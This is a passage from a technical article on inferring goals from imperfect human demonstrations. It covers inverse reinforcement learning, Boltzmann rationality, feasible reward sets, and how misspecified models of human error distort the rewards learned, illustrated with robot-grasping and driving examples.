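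The other methods depend on what people noticed or what the engineers specified. Drivers who follow too closely do not stop and retry, so ReTVL marks nothing unless the recording ends in a failure. Language critiques detect the habit only if someone wrote a rule about following distance. Counter-BC can reach a correct action within Δ of a shared error, but its loss does not favor that action. Diffusion repair may even move the careful driver's actions towards the common ones.

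LEOS-IL's expert check can help it recover when most of the data is bad. In the hardest test, about 90% of the data was bad, and one correct label was enough to show which of the two policies to follow. This works only if all the mistakes belong to one bad policy. If some operators grasp badly and others insert badly, the method may separate operators by their grasping, and checking a grasp would not show whether it has labelled the insertions correctly.

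Results can identify bad actions more reliably than agreement among demonstrators can. A measured stopping distance shows that a gap is too short, however many drivers leave it, and a record of whether the nut ended up on the rod can expose a bad grasp that causes failures. Known bad examples can also help identify actions to avoid. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adapts DWBC by adding a second discriminator for undesirable demonstrations and subtracting its score from the first discriminator's score. Including a few recordings of tailgating in the undesirable set would then lower the weight of that habit throughout the mixed data.

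If an expert has time to check only a few actions, it is efficient to start with states where the demonstrators disagree, because one check can settle which group to follow. But disagreement won't reveal an error that every demonstrator makes, so the expert should also check some states where they all do the same thing.

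## Inferring the goal behind imperfect behaviour

An operator who misses the nut three times before putting it on the rod was trying to put it there all along. Behavioural cloning and its weighted versions copy her actions, so they require a choice of how much each action should count. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates her goal from those actions.

AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard assumptions about how people's goals lead to their actions. People may act optimally, follow Boltzmann rationality, or maximise causal entropy, which means seeking reward while keeping their choices as varied as possible.

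### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from optimal behaviour and describes every reward function that would explain it, of which there are always many. If operators carry the nut straight to the rod, a reward of 1 for a nut on the rod explains this, and so does a reward of 2. A reward that is the same for every action in every state also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine which reward is correct.

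Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that covers all the rewards compatible with an optimal demonstrator:

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ζ(s,a)

Here s′ is the next state, and V can assign any number to each state as long as the rewards stay within the allowed range. The V terms can add reward when the robot makes progress and subtract it when the robot goes back, which changes when the reward arrives but not which policy is best. The penalty ζ(s,a) is zero for actions the demonstrator takes, and zero or more for the others. Optimal demonstrations therefore show that an avoided action is no better than the chosen one, but not how much worse it is. If ζ is zero everywhere and V is the same in every state, the formula gives the constant reward.

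These rewards lead to different behaviour when the situation changes. If someone moves the rod, a robot that maximises "nut on rod" will take the nut to the new position, but one that maximises "nut at these coordinates" will drop it where the rod used to be, even though both rewards fit the original recordings equally well.

### Better options more often

Boltzmann rationality makes use of how often people choose each option. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write the return of a trajectory τ as a weighted sum, R(τ) = ω · Φ(τ). The features Φ(τ) are measurements such as the time taken or the number of collisions, and the weights ω state how much each one matters to the person. The probability of a demonstration is then

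P(τ|ω) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(β R(τ′))

where the sum covers all the trajectories the person could have produced.

Suppose a driver can take a route with a return of 10 or one with a return of 8. The chance that she takes the better route is

e^(10β) / (e^(10β) + e^(8β)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β))

At β = 1 she takes it 88% of the time, at β = 0.1 55%, and at β = 0 she picks at random. Only the difference between the returns matters, so routes worth 110 and 108 would give the same percentages.

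Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses this model to work backwards from choices to goals. It starts with a probability P(ω) for each possible set of weights and multiplies it by the probability of every demonstration:

P(ω|D) ∝ P(ω) Π_τ∈D P(τ|ω)

Suppose one of two routes, A or B, is worth 10 and the other is worth 8, and each is initially equally likely to be the better one. The driver takes A seven times and B three times. Each trip on A multiplies the odds that A is better by e^(2β), and each trip on B divides them by the same number, so the final odds are e^(8β) to 1. The probability that A is better is then 99.97% if β = 1, but only 69% if β = 0.1.

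So β sets how much an algorithm can infer from each choice. Engineers cannot determine β from the recordings alone, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. They have to fix the scale of either the rewards or β, and a wrong value of β can distort the inferred goal.

If several goals remain plausible, the robot can ask the person about them. Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations to form an initial belief, then show the person alternative trajectories and ask which is better. They prove that it is more efficient to collect the demonstrations first. The robot can't control what a demonstration shows, but it can then choose questions that resolve the remaining uncertainty. People must also be able to answer the questions. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour might distinguish well between the remaining goals, but hardly anyone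 could answer it. Questions can also correct for demonstrations that misrepresent what people want. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues which suggests that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves.

### Comparing demonstrated and expected behaviour

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, looks for the single set of weights that makes the recordings most likely. For a task with many steps, it needs a policy that allows for later choices as well. With β = 1, this policy comes from three equations:

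Q(s,a) = ω · f(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here f(s,a) lists the features at one step. Q is the value of an action, and V is a "soft" maximum of those values, which is higher when a state offers several good options. The algorithm solves these equations for its current weights, works out how often the resulting policy would produce each feature, and moves the weights in the direction

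demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts

Suppose operators miss the nut 0.75 times per attempt on average, while a policy with the current weights would miss it three times. The gradient for missed grasps is 0.75 − 3 = −2.25, so their weight falls. The inferred reward then penalises misses even though the recordings contain plenty of them, because operators miss less often than they would if they did not care. The method can therefore infer the operators' goal even when they pursue it clumsily.

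Training stops when the counts match, which means the model's policy also misses 0.75 times per attempt. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that this policy earns exactly the demonstrators' average return if every demonstrator supplies the same number of recordings. To do better, the robot has to pick the actions with the highest inferred value instead of reproducing people's randomness. As with using a low temperature in cloning, this helps only if the inferred reward ranks the right action highest.

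### A shared goal and different skills

Demonstrators who share a goal may differ in reliability, so each can have their own β. The update to the shared weights then multiplies each person's gap between demonstrated and expected counts by their β.

Suppose Ana chooses routes reliably, with β = 1, while Ben is close to guessing, with β = 0.1. At a new fork, Ana takes road C in seven of ten trips and Ben takes road D in nine of ten. If all trips count equally, D leads 12 to 8. When the algorithm weights each trip by β, Ana's lead of four trips for C counts as 4 and Ben's lead of eight trips for D counts as 0.8, so it infers that C is better.

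However, someone who nearly guesses should not take the same road nine times out of ten. Ben may have his own reason to like D. Beliaev and Pedarsani account for this in IRLEED, which extends the ILEED idea of estimating expertise to inverse reinforcement learning. Demonstrator i acts as if the reward were (ω + bᵢ) · f, where ω is the shared goal and bᵢ is a personal bias, and βᵢ controls how consistently they pursue it. If gᵢ is the person's demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones, the gradients are

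- Σᵢ βᵢ gᵢ for the shared weights ω
- βᵢ gᵢ for the bias bᵢ
- (ω + bᵢ) · gᵢ for the precision βᵢ

The last gradient is negative when the modelled person earns more of the reward they seem to care about than the real person did. βᵢ then falls, which makes the modelled person less precise.

The recordings determine only the product βᵢ(ω + bᵢ). IRLEED could therefore explain everyone's behaviour perfectly with a separate goal for each person and no shared goal. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases. A squared penalty is smallest when the biases average out to zero, which pulls the shared goal towards the average of what people seem to want. If nearly all drivers like to follow closely, that preference ends up in the shared goal. The method is not guaranteed to recover the true reward.

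In a simulated grid world, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The gain was largest when demonstrators were consistent but biased. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the researchers trained on fixed recordings from three artificial demonstrators. When the demonstrators were both noisy and biased, IRLEED earned 1.34 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.84 for ILEED and 0.81 for IQ, the method that IRLEED builds on. The comparison favours IRLEED because the researchers produced the mistakes by adding the kinds of noise and bias that it assumes.

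They also mixed an expert program's play of two Atari games with recordings of skilled human players. Adding the human data raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 on Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 on Qbert, while IQ hardly improved. But the human recordings came from browser screenshots whose colours and timing did not match the simulator, so the result is more useful as evidence about mismatched recordings than about human error.

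### When a common mistake looks like a goal

Likelihood methods fit a reward to what people do often, so enough bad data can make a mistake look like the goal. Suppose a careful person with β = 1 takes the right action 90% of the time, and several careless people with β = 0.1 always take the wrong one. If everyone supplies the same number of examples, eight careless people exactly cancel out the careful one. With nine, the most likely reward favours the wrong action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen for any positive values of β that engineers fix in advance, given enough bad demonstrators.

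Learning each person's β from the data can make the inferred goal less accurate. If the model doesn't include personal biases, a person who is always wrong outweighs one who is right 90% of the time. Fitting the first person's choices perfectly and treating the second's as random guesses explains the data better than the reverse. ILEED failed in the same way when most operators took a shortcut, because consistent behaviour gets a higher likelihood whether or not it is good.

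### What a weaker demonstrator can rule out

Another approach starts with every reward that fits the demonstrations and uses extra information to eliminate some. The remaining rewards form the feasible reward set. Poiani and colleagues study the case where an algorithm observes an optimal demonstrator and some weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and several amateurs. The algorithm also receives a bound ξᵢ on how much less reward each weaker demonstrator i earns than the optimal one, from any starting state.

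Suppose the professional chooses action 1 and an amateur chooses action 2, with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1. The professional's choice shows that r₁ ≥ r₂, which leaves half of all possible pairs of rewards. If the amateur loses at most 0.5, then r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.5, which eliminates a quarter of the remaining pairs. A bound of 0.1 would eliminate 81% of them.

These bounds limit the penalty ζ for actions that the optimal demonstrator avoids. An amateur who drives exactly like the professional adds no information. The most informative amateur drives differently but performs almost as well, because this shows that the professional's choices were not essential.

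An upper bound on a demonstrator's loss can never rule out the constant reward, since nobody loses anything under that reward. Poiani and colleagues show that their theory also works when someone specifies a lower bound on the loss. Any lower bound above zero rules out the constant reward.

The extra information requires more data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), an earlier version of the work, proves that the number of samples needed can grow as 1/π_min, where π_min is smaller when the weaker demonstrators take some of their actions more rarely.

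### Learning when nobody is optimal

Kim and colleagues remove the optimal demonstrator. Let d_k(s,a) be the share of time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. If rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, then the demonstrator's average reward is r · d_k, and their suboptimality is

L(r, d_k) = max_d r · d − r · d_k

where d ranges over the behaviour of every possible policy. Engineers declare that demonstrator k is at most ε_k suboptimal, so L(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k. For any one alternative d, this says that r · (d − d_k) ≤ ε_k, which is a linear constraint on the reward. The feasible set R(D) contains the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's constraints at once.

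There are far too many policies to check individually, but a value function v can replace them. A reward is feasible if some v satisfies

(1 − γ) Σₛ μ₀(s) v(s) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every k

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every s and a

where μ₀ is the distribution of starting states. These constraints are all linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can handle them.

For example, Ana chooses between a right action with a reward of 0.75 and a wrong one with a reward of 0.25. She takes the right action 80% of the time, so she loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average. If her average loss is declared to be at most ε = 0.1, the rewards consistent with her behaviour are those that make the right action between 0.5 better and 0.125 worse than the wrong one. Some of these rewards still favour the wrong action, but only by up to 0.125, because Ana avoids it 80% of the time and a larger difference would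 make her lose more than 0.1 on average.

The theory depends on a consistency assumption. Let R* be the target set of rewards, all of which make the ideal policy optimal. The declarations must not exclude any of them:

L(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every r in R* and every k, or equivalently R* ⊆ R(D)

If this holds, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set and never removes a target reward. The shrinkage theorem gives a condition under which the set definitely gets smaller. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited a set Z of state-action pairs, and a new one spends a share α of their time outside it. If the new bound satisfies

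ε′ < α / |Z|

then R* ⊆ R(D⁺) ⊊ R(D), where D⁺ is the enlarged dataset. The proof uses a reward that pays equally for everything in Z and nothing elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under that reward, but the new one loses α/|Z|, so the new declaration excludes it. With 100 visited pairs and α = 0.3, the bound has to be below 0.003. It is that small partly because the rewards must sum to 1. The set can also shrink when this condition fails. The exact requirement is that the new demonstrator loses more than ε′ under at least one reward that was still feasible.

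Two further theorems concern how close the feasible set comes to the rewards that make the ideal behaviour d* optimal. Kim and colleagues measure the gap by the most that d* could lose under any reward still in the set. If some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost ideally, the gap is small:

Gap ≤ min over mixtures (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε)

Here d is the mixture's average behaviour and ε is its average declared suboptimality. If the mixture differs from the ideal by 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.15.

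The other theorem does not need anyone to be close to ideal. Consider any bad reward r̃ under which d* loses more than δ. Suppose that for each such reward there is a good reward r′, under which d* is optimal, and a demonstrator k with

(r̃ − r′) · (d* − d_k) > 0 and ε_k − δ ≤ L(r′, d_k) ≤ ε_k

Then the gap is at most δ. Under the good reward, demonstrator k already loses nearly as much as their declared limit allows. Under the bad reward, the ideal policy's lead over them is larger and exceeds that limit, which rules out the bad reward. A finite number of demonstrators is enough to rule out every bad reward.

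Kim and colleagues describe this as a requirement for sufficient coverage, but having someone who can do each part of the task is not enough. In a task with two junctions, where the right turn at each is worth 1 more than the wrong one, suppose Ana always gets the first right and the second wrong, and Ben does the opposite. Each loses 1, and each would still lose 1 if the rewards were reversed at both junctions, so their declarations would be consistent with either reward. A mediocre demonstrator can rule out the reversed reward if someone knows how much she loses. Cara, who is right 60% of the time at both junctions, loses 0.8 on average under the true reward but would lose 1.2 under the reversed one, so declaring ε = 0.8 for her eliminates the reversed reward.

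### Picking one reward and testing it

The constant reward always remains in the feasible set, so the algorithm needs a rule for picking something more useful. Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that maximises

r · (d̄ − d_base)

where d̄ is the demonstrators' average behaviour and d_base is the behaviour of a policy known to be much worse, such as one that acts at random. They also suggest penalising actions that nobody demonstrated, or adding constraints when someone knows that one demonstrator outperforms another.

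This rule partly restores the preference for frequent behaviour, but only among the rewards that the declarations allow. If every driver tailgates and the declared bounds are loose enough to permit that mistake, rewards that favour tailgating stay feasible, and the rule will probably pick one of them.

The researchers tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves an agent from its entrance to a distant exit. In one test, demonstrator k knew how to use the first k portals, so demonstrator 20 was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The table gives the average amount, over 20 random maps, that the ideal policy would lose under the inferred reward (lower is better).

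| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

With demonstrations from twenty specialists, the feasible-set method had nearly all the information it needed, while maximum entropy gained almost nothing from the additional demonstrators. The researchers set ε to 0.1 for all demonstrators, including the optimal one, so the feasible-set method did not need a precise estimate of each person's skill. For maximum entropy, they set β to 1 for everyone and did not test IRLEED, which could have learned different values.

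A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators named only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. With the feasible-set method, the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name 63.7% of the time after learning from one demonstrator, and 75.2% after learning from all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

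This experiment gave the feasible-set method a large advantage. Its baseline policy wrote "unknown" for every tool, the same mistake the demonstrators made, so the selection rule directly lowered that mistake's score. Real people's errors would rarely match a baseline so closely. The experiment also measured only how the model scored answers, without training a policy to produce them. Neither test used human demonstrations.

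### Who supplies the bounds

The feasible-set method replaces assumptions about β with declarations about ε_k, and someone has to provide them. Poiani and colleagues derive bounds for a few cases where the cause of the suboptimality is known. If a weaker demonstrator has the same goal but discounts the future by γ′ instead of γ, they lose at most

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.98, the bound is 100, which is also the largest loss possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it rules nothing out. A more useful bound applies if the demonstrator's action probabilities stay close to the optimal demonstrator's. Shifting 5% of the probability to other actions in each state causes a loss of at most 10 out of 100. But calculating this bound requires knowing what the optimal demonstrator would do.

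A team could also estimate ε_k from results, such as lap times or the share of shirts that pass inspection. This works best when people can judge the overall quality of an attempt but cannot write down a reward for each step. The team must convert a gap of, say, five seconds a lap into the reward's units before using it as a bound.

If nobody can estimate the bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. Engineers start with loose bounds and gradually tighten them while monitoring the policy's performance on validation tasks and how badly the reward violates the constraints. Bounds that are too loose leave many wrong rewards in the set.

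Bounds that are too tight can eliminate the true reward without any obvious sign. If engineers declare that Ana loses at most 0.05 instead of 0.1, the right action can be at most 0.25 better than the wrong one, which excludes the true difference of 0.5. If they declare her optimal, the only reward left gives both actions the same value. The solver still returns an answer, because the constant reward satisfies any set of declarations. Each time engineers tighten a bound, they should therefore check whether the chosen reward still separates good attempts from bad ones.

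## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

A person's actions depend on their goal and how they choose actions to reach it, but a recording shows only the actions. If an operator opens the gripper above the table, she may want the nut on the table, or she may have meant to put it on the rod and let go too early. An algorithm that infers her goal therefore has to assume something about her errors.

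*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a person's actions reveal little about their reward function without an assumption about how the person errs. The paper defines a planner, p, that turns a reward function R into a policy, π = p(R), and so includes all of the person's skills, habits and biases. Even if a learner knew what an operator would do in every state, any reward function would be compatible with that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless.

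The table gives four explanations for why an operator misses the nut three times and then puts it on the rod. The first three are degenerate in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

| Planner | Reward | What she wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she did, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for each action she took, 0 for the others | To miss three times, then succeed |
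| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for each action she took, 0 for the others | To do anything else |
| Aims for the highest reward but misjudges distances | 1 for the nut on the rod | The nut on the rod |

All four predict the same actions, so more recordings of her cannot tell them apart. When the planner is known, varied recordings can reduce the ordinary ambiguity about rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observing people in environments with sufficiently different dynamics can guarantee that the inferred reward transfers to new environments. For example, moving the rod shows whether she was aiming for the rod or for a fixed position. But if the planner is unknown, one that reproduces her response to every rod position still fits the recordings.

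A robot that cannot rule out any reward also has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

### Why the simplest explanation can be absurd

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description. Suppose the shortest description of the operator's policy takes 10,000 bits. Every explanation that fits must reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than that. The degenerate explanations only add a few instructions to the policy, such as "give 1 for each of these actions". If the instructions take 50 bits, these explanations take about 10,050 bits, which is close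 to the shortest possible.

They argue that the sensible explanation is much longer because it has to specify how biased people are. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to state how much of each price came from bias and how much from taste. This can't be worked out from the prices alone, and people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational.

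This second step is a conjecture and is less secure than the first. The shortest description of the operator's policy may include her goal, since "aims for the rod but misjudges distances" is more compact than a list of movements. The sensible explanation could then be the shortest, and the degenerate ones would need extra instructions. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely. However, the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little code in most languages. Simplicity is therefore not a dependable reason to prefer "she wants the nut on the rod" to "she wants it anywhere else and always fails".

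### Assumptions that rule out the absurd explanations

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. The obvious reply to their argument is to give the algorithm some of these assumptions too.

Boltzmann rationality with a positive β rules out the always-worst planner, because it assumes that people choose better options more often. Kim and colleagues' declared bounds on suboptimality also exclude a reversed reward if they are tight enough. But the bounds leave the constant reward in the feasible set and, with only one demonstrator, a reward for doing exactly what she did. Engineers can exclude this last reward by allowing the reward to depend only on where the nut ends up.

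Asking the operator what she wants also helps in practice. Her answer is another piece of behaviour, so the algorithm has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants, but this is often reasonable. Engineers can also give her a known goal. If they ask her to put the nut on the left-hand rod and she keeps stopping two centimetres short, the shortfall is evidence about her planner. They can then correct for it in tasks where they don't know her goal, if she errs in the same way there.

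The argument means that recordings alone cannot validate the assumptions behind goal inference, and those assumptions will always be somewhat wrong. Goal inference can still work, but how much the errors matter depends on which assumption is wrong and how the inferred reward will be used.

### Assuming the wrong β

In the earlier example of two routes whose returns differ by 2, careless drivers with β = 0.1 take the better one 55% of the time. A learner that sees this percentage and assumes a reliability of β̂ infers a gap of

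log(0.55 / 0.45) / β̂ ≈ 0.2 / β̂

With β̂ = 1, the inferred gap is 0.2 instead of 2, so a strong preference looks like near indifference. In general, the learner multiplies every reward by the true β divided by the assumed β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rescaling for tasks with many steps and notes that more demonstrations do not remove the bias.

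If the robot uses only this reward, the rescaling is harmless, because the better route still has the higher reward. The rescaling matters when the robot weighs the reward against something measured on another scale. If the better route had a toll of 1, drivers would want to pay it, but a robot that values the route at only 0.2 would refuse.

A learner can also go wrong when people are more careful in some situations than in others. Suppose drivers value a quiet road at 1 and a fast road at 2. At home, where β = 1, they choose a quiet road over a noisy one 73% of the time. At a busy junction, where β = 0.1, they choose a fast road over a slow one only 55% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 in both places would estimate the value of quiet at 1 and speed at 0.2. It would then choose a slow, quiet road over a fast, noisy one, even though the drivers value speed more.

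With few recordings, an assumed β that is too high also makes the learner overconfident. If the careless drivers make ten trips, they have a 26% chance of taking the worse route at least six times. If they take it exactly six times, a learner that started from even odds would assign a 98% probability to the worse route being better with β̂ = 1, but only 60% with β̂ = 0.1.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it in simulated navigation tasks. They prove that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person is perfectly rational, the true reward remains a best fit whatever β the learner assumes. Engineers who cannot estimate β well should therefore guess low.

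It is better to measure β, which is lower for people who make noisier choices, than to assume a value. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and fitted β to the results. Inference with the fitted value was about as accurate as with the true one and, when people were very noisy, much more accurate than with the usual default of 1. Comparisons between two trajectories were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, and less informative when it was high.

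### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed planner an algorithm can tolerate. The algorithm assumes a model f, but the person actually follows g. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward R̂ that satisfies

f(R̂) = g(R*)

where R* is the true reward. The error is harmless if every such R̂ agrees with R* in the way that matters. Skalse and Abate use two standards. The weaker one asks whether both rewards have the same best policies, and the stricter one asks whether they rank all policies in the same order.

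| The learner assumes | Same best policies if | Same ranking if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | The person takes all the optimal actions and no others | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | At most β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | At most the weight on varied choices is wrong |

The Boltzmann condition for finding the best policies is fairly weak. Scattered mistakes do no harm, even if they follow no Boltzmann pattern, but a shortcut that most people take does. The same is true for a cloned policy that always takes the most common action.

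The result also explains why the careless drivers caused trouble at the new fork. Their β varied with the situation, which is a bigger departure from the model than a constant β with the wrong value. The learner could still find the best choice at each of the original forks, but could not rank a trade-off between them.

Skalse and Abate's results on β are compatible with those of Ghosal and colleagues because the two papers study different amounts of data. Skalse and Abate consider the reward an algorithm infers from unlimited data, while Ghosal and colleagues consider its guess after a few pieces of feedback.

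### Small errors without small consequences

The table's guarantees assume that the learner uses the person's true discount factor and knows how actions change the world. Both assumptions are risky because estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, and an operator may misjudge how fast the gripper closes.

Consider a learner that assumes γ = 0.99. As with the V terms in Poiani and colleagues' formula, it can add

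0.99 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to any reward without changing the predicted behaviour, where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state and s′ is the next state. If the person really uses γ = 0.98, and a robot pursues the inferred reward with that value, the additions no longer cancel. They leave a bonus of 0.01 Φ(s′) for reaching each state. With Φ = 1,000 at some irrelevant spot, the bonus there is 10, which could easily outweigh a reward of 1 for putting the nut on the rod.

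*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the learner assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, the reward it infers is not guaranteed to rank policies similarly to the true reward. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate had expected the rankings to stay similar. They measure the distance between two rewards, which is 0 if both rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in reverse, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for a slightly wrong model of the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that these problems should affect most models of behaviour, including ones nobody has proposed yet.

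A small error in the observed policy can do even more damage. If route A is worth 0.001 more than route B, drivers with β = 1 take A 50.025% of the time. If B is worth 0.001 more, they take A 49.975% of the time. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, but it would take about 15 million trips to distinguish either percentage from an even split. If the gap really is 0.001, choosing the wrong route hardly hurts the drivers. But the percentages would be the same if the gap were 2 and β were 0.0005, and the wrong route would then hurt them much more.

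These are worst-case results, so a single problematic pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if most rewards would cause no trouble. Limiting the rewards the algorithm may consider can restore the guarantee. If the only possible reward is for one event, such as the nut reaching the rod, the discount example above no longer applies because Φ cannot add bonuses elsewhere. However, the allowed rewards must include the true goal, since the algorithm cannot infer a goal that engineers have excluded.

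### When better models give better goals

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they begin with another bad case. Suppose actions are numbers from 0 to 1 and the person's true goal favours low numbers, but she greatly overvalues a tiny band of actions next to 1. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and sees one action from that band concludes that she wants high numbers. The band can be arbitrarily narrow, so the assumed and true policies can be arbitrarily close.

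This requires bad luck as well as a strange bias. The band may contain her single most likely action and still account for a tiny share of everything she does, so a typical recording would miss it. Hong and colleagues therefore also study the average error over many datasets. If the reward depends on a list of weights ω, they prove that

E‖ω̂ − ω*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π_true ‖ π_model)]

where ω̂ is the learner's estimate, ω* contains the true weights, and KL measures how far the assumed policy is from the person's. The constant c measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak. If the model is nearly right, the true weights explain the data almost as well as the best-fitting ones do. A sharp peak leaves no room for them to be far apart.

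With an average KL of 0.01 and c = 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the weights are typically off by about 0.2 or less. With c = 0.01, the limit on the squared error rises to 2. The theorem does not apply if c is zero, which can happen in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give a small grid where moving up is the best choice when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so someone who moves up could have a goal in either range.

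Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of a wrong discount factor. For a task with five actions and rewards of at most 1, confusing 0.98 with 0.99 gives a KL bound of 500, which is too loose to be useful. The bound does shrink to zero as the two values converge, whereas Skalse and Abate find no such guarantee. The results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single best reward, which excludes the arbitrary bonuses Φ. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true in practice. They also object to measuring the distance between weights, since two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

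Hong and colleagues tested their theory on human play of Lunar Lander. They cloned a "human" policy from the demonstrations of ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash early. The learner, which had to infer the position of the landing pad, initially assumed near-optimal play. As the researchers mixed more of the human policy into this assumption, the inferred position became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and each change moved its model of the human directly towards the right one. A team that corrects one bias while missing another may not improve its results as steadily.

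### Writing known biases into the model

Engineers who know how people make mistakes can include those mistakes in the planner. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for false beliefs and inconsistent plans in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their model represents a person's beliefs as probabilities over possible states of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule. If someone walks to a closed café, the learner can infer that she thought it was open, instead of concluding that she wanted to visit a closed café.

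For inconsistent plans, they use hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's present value is

reward / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose a woman discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay in minutes, with k = 1. A doughnut is worth 10 to her and a meal at a café is worth 18. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is three minutes away and the café five, so their present values are 2.5 and 3, and she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, the values are 10 and 6, and she goes in. Ordinary exponential discounting, by γ^delay, never causes such a reversal.

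If a woman walking to a café goes into a doughnut shop on the way, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that she prefers doughnuts. Under a model of hyperbolic discounting, her choice is compatible with preferring the café. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who does not foresee the temptation, from a sophisticated one, who does. A sophisticated walker might take a longer route to avoid the shop, and that detour is evidence of what she wants.

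Knowing a person's bias can make their goal easier to infer than if they were perfect. A perfect driver's choices show only which route is better. A driver with a known β of 1 takes the better route 52% of the time if it is worth 0.1 more and almost always if it is worth 10 more, so how often they take it also shows how much better it is. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that some kinds of irrationality improve inference in this way if the learner models them correctly.

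If the learner has the wrong model of human error, the benefit disappears. In tests on random tasks and simulated driving, assuming Boltzmann rationality for everyone did much more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who looks only four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because she never considers a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality takes her choice as evidence that the distant reward is not much larger.

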